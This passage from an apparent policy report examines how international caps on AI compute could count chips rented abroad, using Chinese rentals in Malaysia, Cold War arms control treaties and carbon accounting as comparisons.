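| All 400,000 H200s arrive | 90,000 | 1,400,000 | 6% |
| Smuggled chips counted too | 90,000 | 1,660,000 | 5% |

The finished cluster would therefore realistically be 5–9% of China's total, or it could be much less if ByteDance doesn't get a licence. The five deals in the earlier table come to about 200,000 H100-equivalents, or 20% of the 1 million. This figure includes chips that may never arrive and leaves out unreported deals, so it isn't an estimate of everything Chinese companies rent abroad.

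Malaysia's data centre power capacity puts a rough upper limit on the number of AI chips there serving Chinese customers. If half of the 1.4 gigawatts served them and powered only B200s, at about 2 kilowatts each, that would be 350,000 chips, or 875,000 H100-equivalents. The true number must be far lower, since many of those data centres run ordinary processors. Chinese companies' offshore compute is most likely in the low hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents. That is enough to matter for a cap but well below what they have in China.

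### What the governments and companies want

Malaysia wants the investment without becoming a route for smuggling. Since July 2025 it has required a permit for American AI chips to leave the country, though it requires no licence to bring them in. As of mid-November 2026, data centres also did not have to tell the government who their end users were.

The disclosures that the trade minister is seeking would cover chip numbers and each planned data centre's operator and location, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). They would include much of the information needed to count chips by location, but none about customers. The Johor official responsible for investment told The Straits Times that he was unsure how much of the state's computing capacity went to companies that the United States restricts. Malaysia couldn't currently declare its chips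 by use.

The minister has also told data centres to comply with US rules or leave. On 24 November the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on its Entity List, and Malaysia told data centre operators it would advise them not to host or serve any of the seven. By 3 December DayOne had cut ties with Speedmatrix, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). Speedmatrix may own its machines, but it needs a data centre to run them. The episode supports the control basis, although the pressure came from Washington as well as the host country.

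The US government says it wants to stop Chinese companies from using rentals in third countries to get around its chip restrictions. Its new licence requirement begins at 334 B200s, so INF Tech's rental is about seven times the threshold and ByteDance's planned cluster is more than a hundred times. According to Holland & Knight, the Bureau of Industry and Security's disputed reading of its 2023 rule also covers chips that a Chinese company buys indirectly, so Alibaba's deposits could matter as much as its use of the chips. Until that dispute is resolved, it would be premature to call the earlier rentals illegal.

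Beijing has pushed its technology companies to use more Chinese chips, and Tan describes its response to the offer of H200s as lukewarm. He adds that access to rented chips makes China less dependent on importing chips. In a negotiation over caps, Beijing would probably prefer to count chips by location or ownership, since either would keep these rentals out of its total. But an ownership count would include the chips that Chinese cloud companies own abroad, which might make it less appealing to Beijing.

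Nvidia has defended the ByteDance deal. A spokesman told The Wall Street Journal that the export rules "by design" allow companies to build and run clouds outside restricted countries. Nvidia has a financial interest in Aolani's success, because their September agreement includes revenue sharing and credit support.

ByteDance reportedly wants the cluster for research outside China and its overseas customers. It earns about a quarter of its revenue abroad and has AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle. A rule based on the renter's ultimate parent would still count all 36,000 chips toward China, even if engineers in Singapore used them only to serve people in Brazil. ByteDance could fairly object that this isn't Chinese use in any ordinary sense. But negotiators would find it hard to exempt such work, because a model that ByteDance trains in Malaysia for foreign customers would also be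 useful in Beijing.

### Contract length, reserved share and final user

Outsiders rarely know how long a rental lasts. Megaspeed's agreement with Apex runs until March 2028, but ByteDance's term at Aolani isn't public. If ByteDance rented all 36,000 chips there for six months, the rental would add 45,000 H100-equivalents to China's average for the year, rather than the 90,000 for a full year. A building lease, such as Megaspeed's seven-year agreement with YTL for 96 megawatts, doesn't help much in estimating the length of a rental, because the cloud company may change customers before the lease ends.

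The share that a customer has reserved can be even less clear. Apex's deposits cover 615 computing modules in one entry and 440 systems in another, both as amendments to the same agreement. Their price suggests that these are racks of 72 chips. If so, Apex reserved about 76,000 chips if the second entry added to the first, but perhaps only 32,000 if it replaced the first. Those totals would equal roughly 190,000 and 79,000 H100-equivalents, a wide gap even though these records are far more detailed than those the public normally sees.

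The final user is the hardest to identify. Apex described its business in its accounts as "providing procurement activities", and Nscale's filings named Spring rather than ByteDance. Company registers can link both subsidiaries to their Chinese parents, but they don't show whether Alibaba trained its own models on the chips or resold the time to cloud customers, some of whom may not be Chinese. Only Alibaba's customer records would show which, and its Malaysian landlord has no access to them.

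## How arms control treaties counted weapons stationed abroad

Malaysia hosts AI chips that companies from one country own and companies from another use. West Germany was in a similar position during the Cold War, when thousands of American, British and other allied tanks were stationed there. Negotiators who wanted to limit tanks, missiles or warships had to decide which country's total should include weapons based abroad, and their answers differed widely, mostly because they feared different things.

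### Tanks counted by alliance and zone

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which 22 states signed in November 1990, limited tanks and four other kinds of heavy weapon between the Atlantic and the Urals. According to its preamble, as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, a high priority was to eliminate "the capability for launching surprise attack". Western governments had worried for decades about Soviet armour massed in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Negotiators counted weapons by alliance and by location, because it mattered which side a tank would fight for and how close it was to the front.

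NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, could each have up to 20,000 tanks in the whole treaty area, with lower limits for zones nested inside it. Each alliance could have up to 15,300 tanks between Portugal and the Urals, not counting the northern and southern flanks. It could have up to 10,300 in active units in a smaller zone that left out Spain, Portugal and the eastern part of European Russia, and up to 7,500 in active units in an innermost zone made up of Germany, the Low Countries, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. No single state could have more than 13,300 tanks, about a third of the combined 40,000. In practice, this limit was aimed at the Soviet Union. The members of each alliance divided its quota among themselves and told the other side the result.

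An American tank in Germany therefore counted toward the American share and NATO's totals, but not toward Germany's share. It still took up room in the innermost zone that NATO could have given to a German tank.

The treaty counted weapons regardless of which branch of a state held them, unless a listed exception applied, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Article III* explains. Before signing, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, which put them outside the treaty. It then claimed that tanks it had handed to naval infantry and coastal defence units didn't count. The other signatories rejected the claim, and in June 1991 Moscow agreed to offset those tanks with cuts elsewhere. Someone would probably make a similar argument that chips belonging to a university or an intelligence agency don't count.

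### One ceiling for the owner and another for the host

Counting by alliance stopped making sense after the Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe listed the members of each group by name, so when Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in March 1999, their tanks were still counted in the same group as Russia's. Russia feared NATO would station forces in those countries.

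Thirty states signed an adapted version in November 1999, to replace what the White House (1999) called an "obsolete bloc-to-bloc structure". Each state received a national ceiling for its own weapons anywhere in the area. A state with territory in the area also received a territorial ceiling for all the tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery on its soil, foreign ones included. Aircraft and helicopters had only national ceilings, presumably because they can change country within an hour. The full figures are in Tractatenblad's *Verdrag inzake Conventionele Strijdkrachten in Europa* (2001), from the official treaty series of the Netherlands, which kept the treaty's documents. For tanks, some of them were:

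| State | National ceiling | Territorial ceiling | Room for foreign tanks if the state has its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 3,444 | 4,704 | 1,260 |
| Italy | 1,267 | 1,642 | 375 |
| Poland | 1,730 | 1,730 | 0 |
| Russia | 6,350 | 6,350 | 0 |
| United States | 1,812 | None, as it has no territory in the area | – |

A single American tank, in an active unit in Germany, shows how the two versions differ:

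| What happens to the tank | 1990 treaty | 1999 adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| It stays in Germany | Counts toward the US share, NATO's 20,000 and all three nested zones | Counts toward the US national ceiling and Germany's territorial ceiling |
| It moves to Spain | Leaves the two inner zones | Leaves Germany's territorial total and enters Spain's |
| The United States gives it to the German army | Moves from the US share to Germany's, with no change for NATO | Moves from the US national total to Germany's, with no change on German territory |
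| It goes home to Texas | Drops out of every total | Drops out of every total |

If Germany had its full 3,444 tanks, the United States couldn't have put all 1,812 of its own there, because that would have left room for only 1,260 foreign tanks in total. Both governments had to respect the territorial ceiling, Germany by limiting what it let in and the United States by limiting what it sent, so exceeding it by even one tank would have put both in breach. The same rule could apply to the paired ledgers for chips described earlier. If A's firm built a site that pushed H over the ceiling for chips on H's territory, A would also be in breach and would have a reason to stop the firm.

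A state also needed the host country's explicit consent, given in advance and still in effect, to station weapons there. President Clinton singled out this provision as important to Ukraine, Moldova, Georgia and Azerbaijan (GovInfo, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 1999).

Twenty countries, including Russia and the three new NATO members, set their territorial ceilings equal to their national ones. According to the US-based Arms Control Association, this assured Moscow that NATO's enlargement wouldn't increase the number of weapons in those countries. Poland, for example, could permanently host 100 American tanks only if it kept its own tanks at least 100 below its national maximum.

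NATO still wanted to be able to reinforce its new members, so the adaptation let a host temporarily exceed its territorial ceiling by 153 tanks, or by 459 in exceptional circumstances. A military exercise that exceeded the ceiling for more than 42 days became a temporary deployment. The article on temporary deployments set no deadline for ending them, though the states involved had to report on them every two months. If Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic had all used the larger allowance at once, together they could have hosted 1,377 extra tanks. A declaration in the Dutch Treaty Database lists possible threats to Russia's security, including "simultaneous or subsequent use" of temporary deployments in ways that conflict with the adaptation's goals. A compute treaty that exempted short rentals would also let temporary use continue indefinitely if a laboratory could keep renewing a three-month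 contract.

A state could raise its ceiling only if another state lowered its own by the same amount. Unless every party consented, it could raise its tank ceiling by at most 150 over five years, or by at most 40 if its force was small. A similar cap on chip quotas wouldn't stop H from selling quota to A, but it would keep A from buying up other countries' quotas quickly.

The treaty also set rules for weapons in storage. Belarus, for example, could have 1,800 tanks but only 1,525 in active units. It had to keep the rest behind a continuous fence with no more than three gates, and generally had to give 42 days' notice before taking them out. Stored tanks still counted toward the national ceiling. This precedent is stricter than the exemption considered earlier, which would leave sealed, switched-off chips out of the total.

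Separatists in Moldova, Georgia and Azerbaijan had taken some tanks, so no government controlled them. The adapted treaty required every tank in the area to count toward some state's national ceiling, and a state that lost control of its weapons was still bound by its obligations. Negotiators could apply the same principle to chips whose owners are unknown, if they agreed in advance which state would be responsible.

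### Why the adaptation never entered into force

All thirty states had to ratify the adaptation, but only Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine approved it. NATO governments refused to ratify until Russia removed its forces from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised when the adaptation was signed. In the *Joint Statement of the Russian Federation and Georgia* of November 1999, Russia promised to cut its tanks in Georgia by the end of 2000 to 153, the standard allowance for a temporary deployment, and to give up two bases. Georgia agreed to let it keep weapons temporarily at other bases.

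Russia left the last of its agreed bases in Georgia in 2007 but kept troops in Transnistria, a breakaway region of Moldova. It complained that the Baltic states had joined NATO in 2004 without joining the treaty, so no ceiling applied to their territory. In December 2007 Russia suspended its participation in the original treaty, and in 2011 the United States and its allies stopped sharing data with Russia. Russia withdrew in November 2023, and NATO members suspended their participation in response.

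The paired ceilings therefore never took effect. Their failure is only weak evidence against that way of counting, because the governments had agreed on the numbers and disagreed about whether Russian forces had their hosts' consent. But the failure does show that a precise count can't settle a dispute over who is entitled to be in a place, which is a bad sign for an agreement that has to deal with Taiwan. The 1990 version worked better while relations were good. In its first few years, the parties destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons under inspection.

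### Strategic missiles kept at home

New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, avoided the question of how to count their longest-range nuclear weapons abroad by banning both countries from basing them there. It limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers and 1,550 warheads, and provided that strategic arms "shall not be based outside the national territory" of either party ("The World and Japan" Database, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, 2010). Counting by location and counting by owner therefore gave the same totals. The ban barely restricted the two governments, because these missiles can reach their targets from home and submarines can patrol in international waters.

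Bombers could still visit other countries if their government notified the other side. A visiting bomber remained "based" at its home airfield and was only "located" at the one it was visiting, according to the US government's commentary in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*. New START was to last ten years, could be extended by at most five, and expired in February 2026.

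A ban on foreign basing, if applied to chips, would force A's firm to bring the 100,000 chips at Site 2 home or sell them. H would lose an industry, and B's laboratory could still rent the same chips over the internet. Plan A does the opposite by deliberately putting each rival's new data centres in other countries.

Weapons can end up abroad despite a ban on foreign basing if borders change. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, months after signing the first START treaty, its strategic weapons were spread across four countries. Ukraine had the third-largest stock of nuclear warheads in the world on its territory, but Moscow kept control of the launch codes. A 1992 protocol made all four successor states parties to the treaty and left them to divide the Soviet limits among themselves. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan also agreed to give up their nuclear weapons, and had sent the last warheads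 to Russia by the end of 1996.

### Missiles and bombs shared between allies

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, wherever they were. The treaty therefore counted American missiles in Europe as American, but Soviet inspectors needed access to bases in other countries. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message*, the United States signed a separate agreement on inspections with Belgium, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. A treaty on chips could divide duties the same way, with the owner responsible for meeting its terms and the host countries required to admit inspectors.

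West Germany's 72 Pershing IA missiles didn't fit this arrangement. West Germany controlled the launchers and the United States controlled the warheads, as the Los Angeles Times' *The Washington Summit* notes. The United States argued that the missiles belonged to West Germany and so had no place in a deal between the superpowers, while the Soviet Union said its concern was the warheads, according to Time. Both had the facts right but disagreed about whether ownership of the missile or control of the warhead should decide if the deal covered them. Negotiators might disagree in a similar way about a data centre that one country's firm owns and another country's firm can shut down.

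Chancellor Helmut Kohl ended the dispute on 26 August 1987 by promising to dismantle the German missiles once the superpowers had eliminated theirs. In a statement that day, the United States supported him but insisted that those missiles had never been a subject of the bilateral talks (Reagan Library, 1987). The United States thus got the treaty without conceding that an ally's weapons could count as American.

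West Germany gave up little military capability by making the promise. According to the historian Gassert in *West German Politics, the INF Treaty, and the Popular Dynamics of Peace*, the missiles dated from the 1960s and were rapidly losing their usefulness, although they still had political and symbolic value. A host state might make a similar promise about an ageing data centre, but probably not about one full of new chips.

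British submarines carry British warheads on American-made Trident missiles, which come from a pool shared with the US Navy. New START banned transfers of strategic arms to other countries but exempted existing patterns of cooperation. The United States had only one, with Britain, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' document, and Russia acknowledged it during the talks. The treaty's numerical limits applied to the United States' and Russia's own forces, so missiles aboard British submarines counted toward neither country's total.

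The US government reads the exemption broadly, to cover its support for a British deterrent in general and not just a particular missile or sale. That makes it a risky model for exempting existing cloud contracts. If a compute treaty exempted a "pattern of cooperation" between A's firm and B's laboratory, the two could keep adding chips without raising either country's total.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 regulates control of nuclear weapons instead of their numbers. It forbids nuclear-armed members to transfer the weapons, or control over them, to anyone else. Outside experts estimate that the United States keeps about 100 bombs at bases in Europe, some of them for allied pilots to drop in a war. The United States has argued since the 1960s that there is no transfer while American troops guard the bombs, and that the treaty would no longer apply if a general war began. Many non-nuclear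 states reject this reading. Russia criticised it for years, then cited the American practice when it announced in 2023 that it would station its own bombs in Belarus.

This test concerns control in peacetime, whereas the control basis for chips counts them toward whichever state would have them in a crisis. The American position doesn't hold in a crisis, because an ally's pilot could then receive a bomb. A host that seized a bomb couldn't easily use it, since the bombs have electronic locks that need an American code. Chips today have no comparable built-in lock to hinder a host that seized a data centre.

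### Warships under construction for someone else

A count by possible control needs a separate ban on seizure, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 contained one. Its five members limited the replacement battleships and battlecruisers in their own navies to 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The limits on the size of individual ships applied more broadly, to any ship "acquired by, or constructed by, for, or within the jurisdiction of" a member, according to the text in "The World and Japan" Database's *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922).

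Without that wording, a member's shipyard could have built an oversized battleship for a country outside the treaty. Members could still build ships within the limits for those countries, but had to tell the other members when they signed the contract and when they laid the keel. They also couldn't sell or give their own warships to a foreign navy. A compute treaty could use similar wording to cover chips that a member's companies build, buy or host for a non-party.

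Article XVII dealt with the kind of seizure Britain had carried out in 1914. A member at war could not use a warship its yards were building for another country, or had built but not yet delivered. Members could suspend most of the treaty during a war that affected their naval security, but not this article, according to the copy at the National Library of New Zealand. A ban on seizing foreign-owned chips would need the same protection, because a host country would be most tempted to break it when the rest of the agreement was falling apart.

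A treaty can't physically stop a government from taking ships in its own harbour, and the ban was never tested in a major naval war because the treaty expired at the end of 1936. When war began in 1939, Britain took over six destroyers that its yards were building for Brazil, this time by buying them.

### Chemical weapons that one country left in another

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the broadest rule. Each member must declare the chemical weapons it owns or possesses, wherever they are, and any located in a place under its jurisdiction or control, whoever owns them. A member must also report weapons that another state keeps on the member's territory, even at a base the other state controls.

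The Chemical Weapons Convention has special rules for weapons that one state abandoned in another without its consent after 1 January 1925. Japanese forces left chemical shells in China at the end of the Second World War, with estimates ranging from several hundred thousand to about two million. Both countries had to declare them. Japan, as the state that abandoned them, has to provide the money, equipment and expertise to destroy them, while China has to give access and cooperate. The two governments signed a memorandum on the work in 1999. Destruction began in 2010, after the convention's original deadline of 2007, and was still going on in the mid-2020s.

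Declaring a shell twice does no harm, because no state is allowed any. The formula would suit a register of chips like the one in Article V of the MIRI draft, but national caps would also need a rule for whose quota each chip counts toward. The Japanese case suggests that who pays for inspections or removal could be decided separately.

### Where the comparison with chips breaks down

The table applies each treaty's solution to Site 2, which a firm from A owns and H hosts:

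| Model | What would happen to Site 2 |
|---|---|
| CFE, 1990 | It would count toward A's share, and toward a limit on what A's alliance could place in H's region |
| CFE, 1999 | It would count toward A's national ceiling and H's territorial ceiling |
| New START's basing ban | A's firm would have to bring the chips home or sell them |
| New START's exemption for Trident | It could escape the limits if it belonged to an arrangement older than the treaty |
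| Washington Naval Treaty, Article XVII | H could not use the chips in a war |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | A and H would both declare it |

B's laboratory uses 60% of the site but doesn't appear in the table. The tank treaties didn't need a category for remote renters, because whoever uses a tank has to be where the tank is. For the same reason, the CFE Treaty could leave out American tanks in Texas, which would have taken weeks to reach Europe. A chip in Texas can start work for a customer in Europe within seconds, so a compute treaty couldn't cover only one region.

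The British Trident missiles are closer to rented chips, since the United States maintains a shared stock and Britain takes missiles from it. But Britain keeps the missiles aboard its own submarines for long periods, and its government decides whether to fire them. A cloud customer never takes possession of the chips, and the provider can cut off the customer's access the same day.

Tanks also belong to governments. The United States can order its army to bring a tank home, and no corporate restructuring can change which country the tank belongs to. A treaty on chips has to cover private owners, which can restructure, split a site with foreign partners or sell it to a shell company. The CFE Treaty didn't need a rule on corporate nationality, so its national ceilings would be much harder to apply to companies than to armies.

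The territorial ceilings are easier to apply to AI chips. Racks of chips, like tanks, are heavy equipment that inspectors can count, and a host government can usually keep them out. Computing time is more like aircraft, which negotiators left out of the territorial ceilings and counted only toward the total of the state that owned them. But counting by owner wouldn't work for rented chips either, because the owner and the user are often from different countries.

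## What carbon accounting shows about charging the consumer

A Chinese steelworks may burn coal to fill a German order, much as a Malaysian data centre may run chips for a Chinese laboratory. Climate statisticians can count the steelworks' emissions toward either China or Germany, and they have decades of estimates from both methods.

### Two ways to divide 150 units

A territorial account assigns emissions to the country where they are released, while a consumption-based account assigns them to the country that consumes the product. Statisticians convert the first into the second by subtracting the emissions from making exports and adding those from making imports, as Our World in Data's *Share of global CO₂ consumption-based emissions* (2026) explains.

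Suppose country X emits 100 units of carbon dioxide a year, 30 of them to make exports for Y. Country Y emits 50, 10 of them to make exports for X. Their territorial totals are 100 and 50, and their consumption totals are:

X: 100 − 30 + 10 = 80

Y: 50 − 10 + 30 = 70

Both methods give a world total of 150, but X's total is twice Y's under the first and only about 14% higher under the second.

The subtraction is harder when goods cross borders more than once. Suppose 5 of X's 30 export units come from making steel that Y's factories turn into cars and sell back to X. Drivers in X are the final buyers of that steel, so a full consumption account adds the 5 units back to X's total. The totals are then 85 for X and 65 for Y.

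Statisticians trace such chains with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry. For a country c, the calculation is:

E_c = f (I − A)⁻¹ y_c + h_c

- E_c is the country's consumption-based emissions.
- f is a list of the emissions per dollar of output for every industry in every country.
- A is a table of inputs. Each column shows what one industry has to buy from all the others to produce one dollar of output.
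- I is the identity matrix, which plays the role of the number 1 in calculations with tables.
- y_c is a list of the final purchases in country c, sorted by the industry and country that supplied them. It covers purchases by households and governments, as well as investment.
- h_c is the emissions that the country's households produce directly, for example from cars and gas boilers.

The term (I − A)⁻¹ equals I + A + A² + A³ and so on. The first part covers the car itself, the second covers the steel and other parts that the carmaker buys, and the third covers the coal and ore that the steelmaker buys. Later parts go further back in the supply chain and get smaller.

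### Estimates for China, the United States and the EU

*Consumption-Based Accounting of CO2 Emissions* (Davis and Caldeira, 2010) applied this method to trade in 2004 and calculated that 23% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions came from making goods and services that crossed a border. Net exports accounted for 22.5% of the emissions produced in China. Net imports accounted for 10.8% of US consumption emissions, which puts the US consumption total about 12% above its territorial total.

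The Global Carbon Budget, an annual assessment by an international team of scientists, projects fossil emissions of 38.2 billion tonnes for 2026. On a territorial basis, China produces 32% of them, the United States 13% and the European Union 6%, according to CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026). *Beyond the Border* (Oger, 2026) compares the two methods using a new database of traded emissions that covers all greenhouse gases. The table gives its results for 2023 in billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The territorial totals for China and the United States are calculated from the percentages.

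| | Territorial | Consumption | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 15.5 | 14.1 | −9% |
| United States | 5.9 | 6.9 | +17% |
| European Union | 3.3 | 4.0 | +21% |

China is the largest emitter whether emissions are charged to the producer or the consumer. Charging the consumer lowers its total by about 1.4 billion tonnes, more than a third of the EU's consumption-based emissions.

Published estimates often cover different years and gases, which makes it harder to establish how much the models' results differ. The Climate Leadership Council (2022), a US advocacy group, puts China's net exports at about 900 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2019. That is somewhat less than a tenth of China's emissions that year and broadly fits Oger's figure. Eurostat's estimate for the EU, a gap of around a fifth, also matches. Daniel Moran and Richard Wood tested this more directly in 2014 by comparing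 four large input-output databases. When they fed the same emissions data into all four, the results for most major economies differed by less than 10%.

That is close enough to show that Europe is a net importer of emissions, but two good models could disagree by nearly as much as the whole adjustment to China's total. A 10% error would also be too large for a compute cap. On B's cap of 250,000 H100-equivalents, it would be 25,000, or half of Site 3.

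### Why the UN counts emissions by territory

Countries report emissions to the United Nations by territory, following guidelines from its scientific panel on climate change, and they set their targets on the same basis. One reason is that a government can estimate most of its territorial emissions from its own fuel statistics, while a consumption account also requires trade and industry data from its suppliers' countries. In 2019, according to Our World in Data's *How do CO2 emissions compare when we adjust for trade?*, consumption estimates existed for only 119 countries. The missing countries now make up 3% of global emissions, but Oger notes that the EU's consumption accounts are still published later than its territorial ones.

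The other reason is that an importing country has no authority over factories abroad. In March 2009 the Chinese climate official Li Gao argued that importing countries should take responsibility for the emissions from making China's exports. The EU's negotiator, Artur Runge-Metzger, replied that importers would then want the power to regulate those emissions, and he doubted that China would agree. Germany can tax Chinese steel or refuse to buy it, but it can't order a Chinese steelworks to replace its furnace.

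Consumption accounts can also credit the wrong country for a cut in emissions. If X cleaned up the factories that supply Y, Y's consumption total would fall and X's would not change. *Towards a more effective climate policy on international trade* (Dietzenbacher, Cazcarro and Arto, 2020) starts from the principle that an account should credit actions that reduce global emissions and penalise actions that increase them. It concludes that neither consumption nor territorial accounting does this. Under territorial accounting, Y can lower its total by closing a clean factory and importing the same goods from a dirtier one in X, although the world's emissions rise.

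These objections are weaker for rented chips because China's government can directly restrain a Chinese laboratory that rents them. If the laboratory rents fewer chips, China's total on the use basis falls, so China gets credit for its own action.

### Ship and aircraft fuel that no country counts

A container ship may fly Panama's flag, belong to a Greek company, refuel in Singapore and carry Chinese goods to Rotterdam. In 1996 UN negotiators considered eight ways of dealing with emissions from international transport, but governments couldn't agree on one. The options included counting emissions toward the country that sold the fuel, the country of the transport company, the countries of departure and arrival, or the country of the cargo's owner. These options resemble the rival rules for chips.

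Countries report fuel sold for international shipping and aviation separately and leave it out of their national totals. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set emission limits for industrialised countries, left these emissions to the UN's shipping and aviation agencies. The Global Carbon Budget still lists the two sectors separately from countries and projects a 1% fall in each for 2026, according to Europa Press' *Las emisiones de CO2 de combustibles fósiles caerán un 0,4% en 2026* (2026). Together they produce about 3% of fossil emissions.

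A compute treaty could have a similar category for chips whose country the parties can't agree on, such as those in a disputed territory or a jointly run laboratory. Negotiators could then sign without settling every case. But the category would need its own ceiling, because companies could otherwise put new chips in it on purpose.

A small unassigned share matters more for chips than for carbon. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally whoever emits it, so scientists can add the missing 3% to the global total and lose little. In the four-site example, 3% is 34,500 H100-equivalents. One laboratory could use all of them without the agreement assigning them to any country.

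### Do factories move to escape carbon rules?

The Kyoto Protocol limited emissions for some countries but not others, which raised the fear of leakage. A steelmaker could move from a country with a limit to one without and ship its steel back. The first country would meet its target while global emissions stayed the same or rose. *CO2 embodied in trade* describes consumption accounts as a response to this fear, because the emissions from making the steel would still count toward the country that used it.

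If a country's territorial emissions fall while its consumption emissions rise, it may be shifting production abroad. But this comparison can't show whether carbon rules caused the shift, since companies also move for cheaper labour or to be near new customers.

It can also exaggerate the amount. In the example, Y imports 20 units more than it exports. Suppose Y's factories emit half as much as X's for the same goods, so Y would have emitted 15 units to make what X made with 30. Y then avoids 15 units at home by importing and emits 10 to make its exports, so its net offshoring is 5 units. The other 15 of the 20 units come from X's dirtier technology.

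*Which countries have offshored carbon dioxide emissions in net terms?* applies this stricter definition to 45 countries from 1995 to 2018. The United States, Britain and India were net offshorers of emissions and China was a net recipient, but the amounts were small compared with their domestic emissions. *Tracing two decades of carbon emissions using a network approach* finds that individual trade flows became less carbon-intensive over its study period, but growing trade still increased the emissions passing from net exporters to net importers.

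Evidence on the rules themselves is mixed. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr estimated in 2015 that countries' Kyoto commitments raised the carbon content of their imports from countries without commitments by about 8%. Economists studying the EU's carbon market have mostly found little relocation, but the EU gave the most exposed industries many of their permits free, so those industries had less reason to leave.

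Low leakage in steel is weak evidence that computing would not move abroad. A laboratory can sign a contract with a foreign data centre and send its data there the same day, without building a new plant or paying to ship a product as a steelmaker must. A carbon price also only makes production more expensive, whereas a compute cap, once reached, blocks new projects at home.

### The EU's border levy

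The EU's answer is the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, a charge on the emissions from making certain imports. Since January 2026 it has applied to iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. The importer pays the EU's carbon price minus any carbon price already paid abroad. If making a tonne of steel emitted 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the price was €80 in the EU and €20 in the country of origin, the full charge would be:

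2 × (€80 − €20) = €120

The actual charge will be lower until 2034, while the EU phases out free permits for its own producers. The European Commission has proposed covering more products from 2028, according to Oger.

The levy removes much of the advantage of making steel abroad to sell in Europe. It doesn't help European steelmakers that sell in other markets, and a foreign company can send its cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere. It also leaves national totals unchanged, so Indian steel sold in Germany still counts toward India's emissions in the UN reports.

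A compute agreement could separate the charge from the count in the same way. It could keep a territorial count as its main account and require B's laboratory to get a permit from B's own quota before renting chips in H. The check would have to happen when the laboratory signs the contract, because a trained model can cross the border as a file without going through customs.

### A Chinese laboratory, Malaysian chips and Brazilian users

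Suppose a Chinese laboratory rents 10,000 H100-equivalents in Malaysia for a year. It uses 4,000 to train a model and 6,000 to run it for customers, with 70% of the customers' use in Brazil and 30% in China. A territorial account would count all 10,000 toward Malaysia. An account could instead attribute the compute to the laboratory that rented it or, one step further along the chain, to the people who use the model.

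| Where the chain stops | Malaysia | China | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Renter | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Final user, for training and running | 0 | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| Final user, for running only | 0 | 5,800 | 4,200 |

The last row is closer to standard carbon accounts than it may look. The input-output formula treats investment as a final purchase, so the emissions from building a factory count toward the country that invests in it, not the countries that later buy its products. National statisticians also class software that a company will use for more than a year as investment. If a trained model is treated the same way, its training would count toward China and only its daily running would count toward Brazil.

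A security cap should count rented compute toward the renter's country, because the laboratory renting the chips decides what they compute and its customers in Brazil can't redirect them. If the compute counted toward Brazil instead, the laboratory could rent any amount as long as most of its users were foreign, and it could attract more foreign users by making the service free.

Brazil also couldn't manage the total assigned to it. A popular app could put the country over its cap in a month, even if nobody in Brazil had rented a chip. The government could block the app, but the laboratory would still have the chips. Runge-Metzger's objection applies here too, and far more to Brazil than to China.

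Counting only the compute used to run the model toward Brazil would avoid some of this, but inspectors would then have to distinguish running the model from training. The laboratory could describe a training run as customer service, or switch its chips to training after the inspectors left.

The case for tracing compute to the final user is stronger when the question is fairness. China could argue, as Li Gao did about carbon, that it shouldn't give up quota for work done for foreigners. Consumption accounts have helped such arguments before. EDHEC Climate Institute (2025) notes that they changed the debate on equity in climate talks by showing that most developed countries are net importers of emissions. If negotiators wanted everyone to benefit from a similar amount of computing, they would need to know that Brazilians received most of this laboratory's service.

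Even then, charging Brazil for everything would be hard to defend, because the laboratory earns the revenue and keeps the model. Davis and Caldeira suggest that producers and consumers share responsibility for traded emissions, which could make a climate agreement easier to reach. For compute, negotiators could use estimates of final use to set the caps, then enforce them by counting compute toward the renter's state. China might receive a somewhat higher cap because its laboratories serve many foreigners. An error of 10% in the estimate would matter less in setting the caps than in enforcing them, since the parties would be bargaining over the caps.

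### What an invoice records

The available records are another reason to stop at the renter. Statisticians estimate the emissions in an imported car from industry averages, so steel from a clean mill may get the same figure as steel from a dirty one in the same country. The chip-hour account can instead start from billing records, which identify the renter directly.

A compute account that looked past the renter to the final user would also have to rely on estimates. The laboratory would know roughly where its customers were, but some would hide their location and others would be businesses with customers of their own. If a Brazilian bank used the model to serve people in Portugal, a strict final-user account would have to count that compute toward Portugal. Training compute would also be hard to assign, because the laboratory finishes training before anyone knows who will use the model.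 If most users in the first year were Brazilian and most in the second Indian, the technical body would have to revise Brazil's total for a year that had already ended.

Billing records can still list the wrong customer, as the rentals through subsidiaries and suspected front companies in Southeast Asia show. But the provider's figures for chips and hours can be right even then, so inspectors who discover the real renter can reassign the whole amount to the correct country.

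## What tax rules and economic statistics show about multinational firms

Tax inspectors also work from invoices, but these are often invoices that one part of a company has sent to another. Governments have spent about a century working out how to divide a multinational's profit between countries, and statisticians have to divide the same companies' loans, equipment and output.

### Residence, local presence and internal prices

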